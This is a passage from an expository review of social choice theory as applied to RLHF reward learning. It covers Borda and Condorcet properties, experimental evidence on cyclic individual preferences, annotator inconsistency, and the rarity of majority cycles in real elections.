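Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works well despite these flaws in reward learning because developers usually pay for only one judgement of each pair. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of outputs for a prompt, though different annotators may judge different pairs. They prove that the reward model then puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and recovers the whole majority order if there are no cycles.

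The proof uses each output's total wins. When each pair is judged once, this total is the number of rivals the output beat, so Borda and Copeland rank the outputs in the same order. An output that beat all its rivals has the most wins and ranks first.

The theorem is correct, but "majority" in it means the single recorded judgement, not the majority of annotators, let alone users. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises the result as RLHF satisfying Condorcet consistency under this labelling assumption, which is easy to misread as a claim about people.

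Suppose a large population splits as in the five-annotator example, with 60% ranking the outputs A, B, C and 40% ranking them B, C, A, and the developer asks a different random person about each pair. A is the population's Condorcet winner, but it wins both of its comparisons only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the judgements form a cycle and the scores tie. If one person judges all three pairs, as when a contractor ranked a set of outputs for InstructGPT, A comes first 60% of the time. The reward model then reproduces that person's ranking, which satisfies the theorem but gives the developer little information about anyone else's preferences.

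Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency they prove is "largely incidental" and results from limited annotation budgets. For developers who collect several judgements per pair, they propose "Copeland RLHF", which fits the scores to only the majority result for each pair. If each output's score can vary freely, the scores rank the outputs in the Copeland order. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects already reduce judgements to majority labels, treating the minority's answers as noise.

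The next table gives the chance that A or B comes first in the same population, with different people judging each pair. Ties make up the remaining probability.

| Judges per pair | All judgements: A first | All judgements: B first | Majority labels: A first | Majority labels: B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| 101 | 3% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

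The choice of method almost completely determines the winner when about a hundred judges compare each pair. With three judges per pair, both methods often fail to pick the winner they are meant to find, and changing the rule affects the result less than which judges happened to be asked. Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, as Copeland's rule does.

Assuming one judgement per pair also means treating each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from all of them together. Suppose a thousand users ask nearly the same question, the AI model writes nearly the same three answers each time, and one person judges each pair for each prompt. A reward model that scores similar answers similarly will in effect learn from a thousand judgements per pair, split 60 to 40 where the population is, and will put B first, as in the bottom row of the table. *Theoretical Tensions in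 RLHF* therefore better explains how a reward model behaves if it memorises each prompt than if it generalises, as developers want it to. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues more broadly that results from voting theory may need reinterpreting because elections and RLHF are different problems.

### Borda as a compromise

Following Borda may not be a flaw. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable outputs over those that have narrow majority support but face strong opposition. This is a reasonable goal for a single assistant that serves everyone.

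There is also a statistical argument for Borda. Suppose each output has an average value across the population, and hidden differences between annotators add random variation to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if this variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions Borda ranks outputs by their average value. The assumption is plausible for careless errors, but it fails when a joke that some people love and others hate is compared with a plain answer that everyone finds adequate, because opinions of the joke vary much more.

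Borda can then produce a badly wrong ranking. In one of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2. Another 30% value A at 0, B at 3 and C at 2, and the remaining 10% value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. A's average value is 6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and majorities prefer A to B and B to C, but Borda ranks B first.

But if A is worth 4 to its supporters instead of 10, its average falls to 2.4. Every person still makes the same choices, so Borda still picks B, which is now the best output on average. The comparisons are identical in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank outputs by average value. The same limit applies to their example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are wealthy and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. With just two options, Borda and majority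 rule agree, and both would choose the answer that omits the grants, however much the poorer students need the information.

Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case analysis of annotators who value every output between 0 and 1 and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a parameter $\eta$ that measures how reliably they pick the output they value more. Without the penalty on drift in training, the best output's average value can exceed the Borda winner's by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\eta$ and no faster than $\eta^2$. When each annotator makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case factor of at least about $\eta/2$, and one that works directly from the pairwise preferences achieves this bound. Borda's worst-case factor is therefore at least twice the unavoidable one when $\eta$ is large. These bounds describe extreme populations, and typical losses may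 be much smaller.

Under Borda, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who rank A first pretend that B is their last choice, B drops from 7 points to 5 and A wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have this incentive. Paid annotators who work separately would struggle to coordinate, since they would need to know how the others intend to answer, but an organised group on a public leaderboard might manage it.

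A more familiar complaint is that compromise produces bland writing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that the Borda effect, in addition to any deliberate safety training, may partly explain why chatbots can feel like a "safe average". This is a plausible prediction from the theorem. To test it, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on the same judgements with different aggregation rules, and check whether the Borda version writes more blandly.

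## Experiments on whether one person's choices form cycles

In most of the calculations so far, every annotator has a consistent ranking, so cycles come only from combining several people's judgements. Psychologists and economists have long tested whether individuals are this consistent by asking them to choose repeatedly among a few options, usually gambles for modest sums. They still disagree about how often one person's preferences form a cycle, mainly because mistakes and changes of mind can also make a person's choices form one.

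### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure of one person's consistency. She compares every pair of options once, and the researcher counts the circular triads, the groups of three options that form a cycle. The count follows from each option's total wins. In a triple with no cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with $a_i$ wins beats $a_i(a_i-1)/2$ pairs of rivals, so it comes top in that many triples. Subtracting these from all the triples among $n$ options leaves the circular ones:

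$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{a_i(a_i-1)}{2}$$

Five options make ten triples. A person with a consistent ranking gives the options 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so none of the ten triples is circular and $d$, the number of circular triads, is zero. The most inconsistent person gives every option two wins and produces five circular triads. Someone who flips a coin for each pair produces 2.5 on average.

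The number of circular triads depends heavily on which pair of options a person gets wrong. If a person who ranks the options A, B, C, D, E mistakenly chooses B over A, she produces no circular triads and looks like someone with a different ranking. If she mistakenly chooses E over A, she produces three. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give a more extreme example with 102 options in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Reversing two options two places apart creates one circular triad, while reversing the first and the last creates 100.

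A single round of choices also cannot show whether a cycle is real. Suppose an annotator has a consistent ranking but slips on 10% of comparisons. About 9% of her triples will be circular, but if she judges the same three pairs twice, the chance that she gives the same cycle in both rounds is less than 1%. For someone with a real cycle and the same slip rate, the chance of giving that cycle in both rounds is $0.9^6$, or 53%. Repeats also let the researcher estimate the slip rate, because a person who slips 10% of the time gives different answers to the same question 18% of the time. These calculations assume that slips are independent. An annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it even if it was a mistake, so experimenters usually put unrelated choices in between.

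### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment is Amos Tversky's, published in 1969 as "Intransitivity of Preferences". He used five gambles, each with one prize and a stated chance of winning it. Regenwetter and colleagues later converted the prizes to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
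| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Participants saw each chance as a slice of a wheel. The chances in neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, which is hard to see, so a person may ignore them and take the larger prize. The difference between a and e is obvious, and there she may prefer the better chance. She would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

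Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, so his results cannot show how common cycles are. Each of the eight judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time, and checked these preferences for cycles. This tests weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if a person usually chooses A over B and B over C, she chooses A over C at least half the time.

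Tversky found violations and concluded that people can have intransitive preferences. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with a corrected significance test, and only one violation remained statistically significant. Few researchers noticed the correction, which Regenwetter and colleagues found had fewer than 25 citations over 20 years, compared with more than 600 for Tversky's article.

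### How consistent preferences can look cyclic

Even a significant violation would not prove that a person has cyclic preferences. The annotator from earlier weighed accuracy, clarity and brevity together and chose in a cycle every time. Suppose instead that she uses only the criterion on her mind at the time, and uses each one a third of the time. Every choice now follows one of three consistent rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. But over many repeats she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's cycle, with one person's changing priorities in place of three voters.

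Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Each ranking in the mixture can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, which limits the choice probabilities:

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) + \Pr(B \text{ over } C) + \Pr(C \text{ over } A) \le 2$$

The annotator with changing priorities reaches this limit, called the triangle inequality, without exceeding it. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time exceeds it, even though her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. With five options and no ties allowed, there are 20 such inequalities, and any set of probabilities that satisfies them all could come from a mixture of rankings.

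Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but the result was statistically significant for only one of them and right at the 5% threshold for another. The number of broken inequalities did not reliably indicate the strength of the evidence. One participant broke six by small amounts that chance could easily explain, and the evidence against consistency was slightly stronger for another who broke only one.

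Regenwetter and colleagues then reanalysed 107 datasets from earlier studies that had pooled different people's choices. Twelve datasets broke the inequalities. Four of those violations were significant, which is about as many as a 5% test would produce by chance. The pooled data are weak evidence about individuals, because the choices of people with opposite cycles can cancel out. Two earlier studies had enough repeated choices from unscreened individuals to test each one separately. One found no significant violations among five people, and the other found them in four of 12 birds.

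Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair 20 times in three sets of gambles: Tversky's, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student broke the inequalities significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes. Two significant results in 54 tests is no more than chance would produce. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

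Their data also show that a raw count of circular triads can mislead. They arranged each student's choices in a set into 20 complete rounds, which together contain 200 triads, so someone choosing by coin flip would average 50 circular ones. The two cases with significant violations had 29 and 46 circular triads. The cases with no significant violation had between 0 and 55, and the highest of these counts probably came from students who found the gambles about equally good and chose almost at random.

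The triangle inequality can, however, misclassify people in both directions. A person with a real cycle who slips a third of the time on every pair chooses each winner two-thirds of the time, exactly like the annotator with changing priorities, so she passes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) describes a person who fails despite consistently ranking the options A, B, C. She slips on 5% of her A–B and B–C choices but 25% of her A–C choices, so her probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. The students' results are therefore evidence against strong, steady cycles among these gambles, but they don't rule out weaker ones.

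### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that earlier experiments had found few cycles because they used the wrong options. They built theirs from a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. In one set of three lotteries, each lottery has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 for certain.
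- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. A person who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick judged 11 such triples, including a control that resembled the lotteries in older experiments. They judged every pair twice, and each then played out one randomly selected decision for real money. Across the ten test triples, 26.5% of the sets of three choices were cyclic, compared with 6% in the control. The rate was 59% for the triple above, which was the fourth in the experiment.

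A high rate of cycles does not by itself show that a person's preferences are cyclic. People whose rankings change from one choice to the next can produce cycles up to a third of the time. Butler and Pogrebna put this limit at 8/27, or about 30%, but their calculation covers only one direction of the cycle, and the opposite direction adds another 1/27. A person with a fixed ranking can produce cycles even more often if she finds one pair much harder to compare than the others. If she ranks the lotteries X, Y, Z, always follows that ranking between neighbouring lotteries, and is equally likely to choose X or Z when offered those two, half her sets of choices will be cyclic.

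The repeated answers are more informative. In the ten test triples, students gave the same three answers in both rounds on 366 of 1,000 occasions. Of these repeated patterns, 117 (32%) were cycles, compared with the 25% that coin-flipping would produce. If most cycles came from slips, they should have been rarer among repeated patterns. The more consistent half of the students also had more cycles, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other half.

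Small changes to the lotteries made cycles much less common. Butler and Pogrebna made another triple by swapping the lowest prizes of X and Z and raising Z's top prize to 30. Cycles fell from 119 of 200 sets of choices to 42. In a pilot study, 19 of 27 people had cycled on the original triple, so the researchers already knew it was unusually likely to produce cycles. Their experiment shows that cycles can be common among carefully chosen options, but not how often people meet such options elsewhere.

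Between the two rounds, the students also ranked all three lotteries in each triple, much as the InstructGPT contractors ranked whole sets of outputs. The rankings often contradicted the paired choices. Students who judged a pair twice gave the same answer 68% of the time, but students who chose Z over Y in a pair kept that order in the ranking only 47% of the time. In the fourth triple, students chose Z over Y 129 times and reversed that order in 97 of the corresponding rankings. Asking for a ranking therefore prevents a cycle from appearing and can also change which option a person puts first.

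### Separating slips from real cycles

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeats to estimate how many of the students had real cycles. His model gives each pair its own slip rate and divides the students among the eight possible patterns of preference, two of them cyclic. It assumes that each student keeps the same pattern in both rounds and that slips are independent. If the slip rates are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, a student with a real cycle gives it in both rounds with probability

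$$(1-e_1)^2(1-e_2)^2(1-e_3)^2$$

The model has a similar formula for each of the 64 possible combinations of first-round and second-round answers. Birnbaum chose the slip rates and the shares of students that best matched the observed counts.

He found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the 11 triples:

| Triple | Students who repeated the cycle | Estimated share with a real cycle | 95% interval |
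|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 of 100 | 51% | 40–62% |
| 7 | 12 of 100 | 34% | 19–52% |
| 10 | 17 of 100 | 38% | 24–59% |

The average for this cycle over all 11 triples was 18%. Requiring every student to have a consistent ranking made the model fit significantly worse in eight triples, so other triples may also include small numbers of students with cyclic preferences.

The estimate for triple 4 is the least reliable of the three. At the slip rates Birnbaum estimated, a student with a real cycle would repeat it about 34% of the time. The model therefore predicts that 17 or 18 students would repeat the common cycle, but 26 did. It also implies that 37% of students had the opposite cycle and that about 13 of them would repeat it, but nobody did. Birnbaum reports that the model fits this triple poorly, partly because 33 students abandoned the common cycle in the second round and only 13 adopted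 it. The ranking task between the rounds may have changed their minds. The model fits triples 7 and 10 much better, and they provide stronger evidence that around a third of the students had cyclic preferences.

In all three triples, the cycle ran in the opposite direction to the paradox. Students tended to choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, whereas picking the likelier winner would produce the opposite choices. Birnbaum therefore rejects that strategy as an explanation and finds the results closer to regret theory, in which people give extra weight to the pain of missing a large prize. Butler and Pogrebna had anticipated that the lotteries' average payoffs might lead people to choose this way, but the cycles they produced do not confirm the theory they used to design the lotteries.

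### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add a second kind of evidence, the time a person takes to decide. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B, and the strength and direction of her preference vary from one choice to the next. If she picks A 60% of the time but slowly, and B 40% of the time but quickly, her average preference may still favour B.

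The method gives a verdict for A only if, at every time limit, she has picked A within the limit at least as often as B. Because faster choices mean stronger preferences, this implies that $v$ exceeds any positive value $s$ at least as often as it falls below $-s$. Her average preference is

$$\int_0^\infty \left[\Pr(v > s) - \Pr(v < -s)\right] ds$$

which then cannot be negative. The argument works for any distribution of momentary noise, as long as the noise averages zero. It also allows a person's ranking to change between choices. If the verdicts on A over B, B over C and C over A all hold, and she isn't simply indifferent, then noise around a consistent set of values cannot explain them.

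They applied this test to two existing lottery experiments with 60 and 30 participants. The test was conclusive for about 57% of choices in the first experiment and 77% in the second. Among loops of three or more lotteries in which every pair had a conclusive result, an average of 19% of a participant's loops in the first experiment and 14% in the second were real cycles by this standard. These percentages exclude loops with any inconclusive pair. Counting those loops as non-cyclic gives a lower bound of roughly 4% in the first experiment and 6–8% in the second.

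The theorem applies to exact choice frequencies and response times, but the experiments provided only estimates from a limited number of repeats, so some verdicts on close pairs are probably wrong. Even so, the result weakens the claim that noise explains nearly all the cycles in this kind of experiment. In the most common cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, and then accepted a much worse chance for much more money, which brought them back to where they started. An annotator might do something similar with a series of drafts, each slightly longer and more complete than the last.

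### Repeated judgements of AI outputs

People choosing between gambles are given exact prizes and probabilities, but annotators judging text must also decide which qualities matter. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for signs that annotators lack stable opinions. The first was PRISM, in which people scored AI responses in conversations, and the second was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful users' prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

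They used a language model to measure the similarity of items that the same annotator had scored. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Some of these differences may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical prompts and responses, and 44 of those also came from the same AI model. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

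The clearest evidence comes from exact repeats in PRISM. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and most of the rest as opinions that people formed on the spot. These labels depend on the researchers' reading of each case. They selected the 44 repeats because the scores differed, so the total does not show how often annotators change their scores.

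The measure compares two scores for similar items, not choices among three outputs, so it doesn't count cycles. It would make an annotator with a consistent ranking look inconsistent if their scoring was unsteady, and it would miss an annotator who repeated the same cycle every time. The findings suggest that slips and passing moods are common in human feedback, which would produce some false cycles in single rounds of comparisons.

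Inconsistency still affects the combined result. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators below the median for inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may also favour people with strict views. It can also change close majorities by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

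They note that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely ask one person to rate the same output twice, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether an apparent cycle is real or a mistake. *TASTE* reports no individual cycles among its designers, but they judged graphics, and people may judge text differently. A test on text could follow Butler and Pogrebna's design. Three answers make three pairs, so judging each pair twice would take only six comparisons per annotator. The annotators would need to judge the pairs separately instead of ranking all three answers.

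## What ballots and surveys show

Elections and opinion surveys are the largest record of many people's preferences among the same options. They contain very few majority cycles. Different aggregation rules also tend to pick the same winner, but they agree much less on the full ranking.

### Cycles in national elections

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which doesn't show how voters compare the other candidates. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) therefore uses post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021, with about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella treated a higher rating as a preference and equal ratings as indifference, then worked out the result of every majority contest.

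All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle instead, and even that case is doubtful. To measure the effect of chance, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents, a method called bootstrapping. About 74% of the Peruvian samples had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97% of samples.

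Four other elections had a Condorcet winner but a cycle further down the ranking. In total, five of the 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates formed a cycle. Random rankings would have produced about 700 cycles.

Disagreement between rules was more common. The Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases, so the two rules gave different results in about 17 elections. Plurality matched the Condorcet winner less often, although this comparison is less direct because it uses the votes people actually cast. The Condorcet winner became the largest party in 61% of elections under proportional representation and won the most votes in 79% of presidential elections. Vicente Fox won the Mexican presidency in 2000, although by Barbaro and Kurella's count he would have lost a two-way vote against each of his rivals.

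Earlier evidence was more limited. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed that evidence and concluded that the paradox's empirical relevance was "still unsettled". By then, researchers had published 47 studies covering 265 elections, but most studies covered only a few elections each. Van Deemen and Vergunst (1998), in *Empirical Evidence of Paradoxes of Voting in Dutch Elections*, examined four national elections between 1982 and 1994. In 1994, the centrist party D66 was the Condorcet winner with only 15.5% of the vote.

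Real preference cycles occur. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danes to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Barbaro and Kurella count two national elections in the earlier literature that probably had a cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016. They also cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, most of which had no party that strictly beat every other. Every election in that study had at least one party that no rival beat, so the lack of a strict winner was due to ties rather than cycles.

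### The American Psychological Association ballots

The best-known comparison of rules on real ballots is *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (Regenwetter, Kim and colleagues, 2007). Michel Regenwetter, who also led the reanalysis of Tversky's gambles, and his co-authors obtained the ballots from four presidential elections of the American Psychological Association (APA), held from 1998 to 2001 with five candidates each. *APA Election Data* (2017), in the public ballot archive PrefLib, lists between 17,469 and 20,239 voters per election.

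The APA used the Hare system, also called instant-runoff voting. This system repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. Voters rank the candidates but can leave some out, so researchers have to decide what an omission means. The 2007 study assumed that voters prefer every candidate they rank to every candidate they leave out, and are indifferent among those they leave out.

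Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioural social choice*, extended the analysis to 2005 and added a second reading of the ballots, which counts a preference between two candidates only if the voter ranked both. They resampled each year's ballots 10,000 times, each time drawing as many as voters had cast, and worked out the majority, Borda and plurality orders for every sample. The confidence that there was no cycle was close to 100% in all eight elections under both readings.

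The table shows how often the rules chose the same winner under the first reading. For comparison, it includes simulated electorates whose voters rank candidates at random, with ties allowed.

| Ballots | Majority and Borda | Majority and plurality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 68% | 51% | 46% |
| 1998 and 2000–2004 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1999 | 99% | 79% | 79% |
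| 2005 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

In 2005, majority voting and Borda chose one candidate and plurality chose another. All three rules agreed in 2% of the 2005 samples under the first reading and in 63% under the second, which treats omitted candidates differently. The choice of reading barely affected the other seven elections.

Resampling shows how much the result might change if slightly different members had voted, but not whether a different organisation would get the same result, because every sample comes from the same ballots. Popova (2012), in *The robust beauty of APA presidential elections*, widened the comparison to seven rules and 13 APA elections, and found that the rules often agreed on both the winner and the full order. These elections still came from one professional body, whose members probably divide along similar lines from year to year.

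### Elections without a Condorcet winner

Elections without a Condorcet winner are a harder test of the rules, because there is no such candidate for them to agree on. National elections provide too few of these cases, so *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) looked for them in other data.

Most of the "votes" in these datasets are not human preferences. In one dataset, each stage of the Tour de France ranks the riders by time. In others, each country's Spotify chart ranks songs, or each quality-of-life indicator ranks cities. Each of 12 datasets was used to create 500 elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 votes drawn at random. Elections of this size are much more like a small group of annotators comparing many outputs than a national electorate.

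Overall, 86% of these elections had a strong Condorcet winner, one that beats every other candidate. Another 8% had only a weak one, which ties with at least one rival and loses to none. Ties happen easily when the number of votes is even, so the lack of a strong winner often doesn't mean there is a cycle. In the datasets where the votes were most alike, such as weekly boxing rankings, about 96% of elections had a strong winner.

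Only 37% did in the city dataset. Its indicators often conflict, since a large city may have good healthcare but bad pollution. The exact rate deserves little weight, because all 500 city elections drew their 30 votes from the same 12 indicators. But the conflict between indicators resembles disagreement between annotators who judge the same answers by different criteria.

Boehmer and Schaar compared the winners under plurality, Borda, Copeland, Hare and plurality with a runoff between the top two. Across all elections, agreement between two rules ranged from 74% for Borda and plurality to 96% for Hare and the runoff. In elections without a strong Condorcet winner, agreement was 27 to 48 percentage points lower for every pair except Hare and the runoff, which still agreed 82% of the time. Borda and plurality must therefore have agreed in less than half of these elections. Borda and Copeland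 still agreed fairly often, and so did plurality, Hare and the runoff with one another, all of which rely on first choices.

Boehmer and Schaar conclude that rules seem similar mainly because most elections have a Condorcet winner and most rules favour it. Borda and plurality each chose the Condorcet winner in 88% of the elections that had one, but the overall figures imply that the two rules picked different winners in about a fifth of those elections. In the city elections that had a Condorcet winner, plurality chose it only 46% of the time.

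### Agreement on the winner and on the full ranking

Two rules can choose the same winner but rank the other candidates differently. In the APA elections, under the first reading of the ballots, the majority and plurality orders put the same candidate first in seven of eight years, but their full orders matched in only two. Across the eight elections, plurality reversed 12 of the 80 pairs in the majority order, for an average Kendall's tau of 0.70. Borda reversed only one pair, for an average of 0.98.

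Boehmer and Schaar found much weaker agreement in elections with 15 candidates and 30 votes. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares each candidate's position in two rankings and, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. Of the six rules they compared, only Kemeny, Borda and Copeland had average correlations above 0.5 with one another. Correlations were even lower in elections without a Condorcet winner, and in the city elections most of the rules produced unrelated rankings. Even in the boxing elections, where the votes were most alike, plurality's ranking had little in common with the others.

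Plurality is a poor way to rank many candidates with few votes. With 30 voters and 15 candidates, each candidate gets two first-place votes on average. If most of the votes go to a few favourites, many candidates tie on zero, and their order depends on how the researcher breaks ties. Earlier studies had reported much closer agreement, which Boehmer and Schaar attribute in part to those studies having fewer candidates and many more voters.

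The votes also agree less about middling candidates. Boehmer and Schaar counted how many candidates two votes had in common in their top eight, middle eight and bottom eight places. The average was 6.1 at the top, 5.3 in the middle and 6.1 at the bottom, compared with 4.3 expected by chance in each group. A rule has to order the middle of a ranking from weaker evidence, so small differences in method affect the result more there. This matters more to someone who publishes a leaderboard or fits scores to every output than to someone who wants only the best option.

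### Why large electorates rarely have cycles

The number of voters is one reason, though a large electorate doesn't prevent cycles by itself. Regenwetter and colleagues prove that, as a random sample grows, its Borda or plurality order approaches that of the whole population, if the population has no exact ties. They had shown the same earlier for majority voting. A large electorate therefore reproduces the population's pattern, including any cycle, and the rules agree in large samples only if they agree in the population.

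A small sample often shows the wrong winner when the majority is narrow. The near-perfect agreement in most APA elections comes from samples of about 18,000 ballots, and samples of five drawn from the same ballots could give very different results.

The number of voters also affects which rules perform badly. In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2014) simulated elections designed to match real ones. Most paradoxes and ties were less common under the Black and Nanson rules, which always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, than under other rules, especially with few voters. Plurality was among the worst rules, particularly with many voters.

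Whether cycles occur depends more on a shared dimension of opinion than on the number of voters. As with answers that differ only in length, voters who prefer parties closer to their own position on a left–right scale never rank the middle one of three last, so no cycle can occur. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Real voters almost never meet this condition perfectly. Boehmer and Schaar found that only 1.3% of the elections they studied did, nearly all of them boxing rankings. They also cite a study of two sets of ballots from Ireland's 2002 election, where meeting the condition would have required removing more than 95% of voters.

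An approximate version of the condition is enough to make cycles unlikely. Call the parties L, M and R, suppose nobody ranks two of them equally, and let $x$ be the share of voters who rank M last. For majorities to prefer L to M, M to R and R to L, the share of voters with the ranking L, M, R must lie between

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - x \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If 5% of voters rank M last, a cycle in which L beats M, M beats R and R beats L requires between 45% and 50% of voters to rank L first, M second and R last. Below 45%, L cannot beat M, because only these voters and those who rank M last prefer L to M. Above 50%, L beats R. A cycle in the other direction requires the same support for the ranking R, M, L. Support in this range doesn't guarantee a cycle.

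Barbaro and Kurella found that voters tend to rank centrist parties last less often than the parties on either side. The left–right distance between a respondent and a party accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. Their higher figure of 83% also includes differences between individuals and between elections. They found three dimensions of opinion in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. Voters' preferences were therefore far from one-dimensional, but still orderly enough to prevent cycles.

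Clear margins also help prevent cycles, and one may be enough. In Germany in 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats, and 772 had the opposite preference. The result flipped in about a quarter of Barbaro and Kurella's resamples, which left the winner in doubt, but no cycle appeared because both parties beat the Greens comfortably.

The Dutch election of 2017 had no such safeguard among three of its parties. Of 938 respondents, 376 preferred the conservative VVD to GroenLinks, a left-wing green party, and 368 preferred the reverse. D66, which lies between them, beat VVD by 342 to 327 and led GroenLinks narrowly. The easiest way to produce a cycle would be to put GroenLinks ahead of VVD and VVD ahead of D66, while keeping D66 ahead of GroenLinks. But people who prefer GroenLinks to VVD usually prefer D66 to VVD as well, so adding more of them makes it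 harder to put VVD ahead of D66. Only voters who rank GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 third help with both changes, and there were just 50 of them. This ranking places the middle party last, which is rare when voters judge parties along a shared dimension.

Voters and survey respondents also all judge the same options, which avoids the extra cycles that appear when different people judge each pair. Whether annotators meet any of these conditions depends on who they are and what they compare.

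### How incomplete ballots and selection affect the counts

Incomplete ballots can hide a cycle. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. If each voter instead lists only a first choice, and the researcher treats the unlisted candidates as tied for last, A beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 4 to 2, and B beats C by 3 to 2, so the cycle disappears.

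This treatment also makes the rules look more alike. When every ballot lists one candidate, the majority, Borda and plurality orders all follow the count of first choices, so they are identical. Short ballots therefore bias the results towards both reassuring findings, few cycles and close agreement. The second reading of the APA ballots avoids this problem, because a ballot with one name then adds nothing to any pairwise contest. There were still no cycles under that reading, and the agreement over winners was almost unchanged in six of the eight elections, which makes the APA results more convincing.

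When a respondent hadn't rated a party, Barbaro and Kurella likewise ranked it last for that person. As a check, they instead gave each unrated party the median rating from other respondents. This sometimes changed the Condorcet winner, but cycles remained just as rare.

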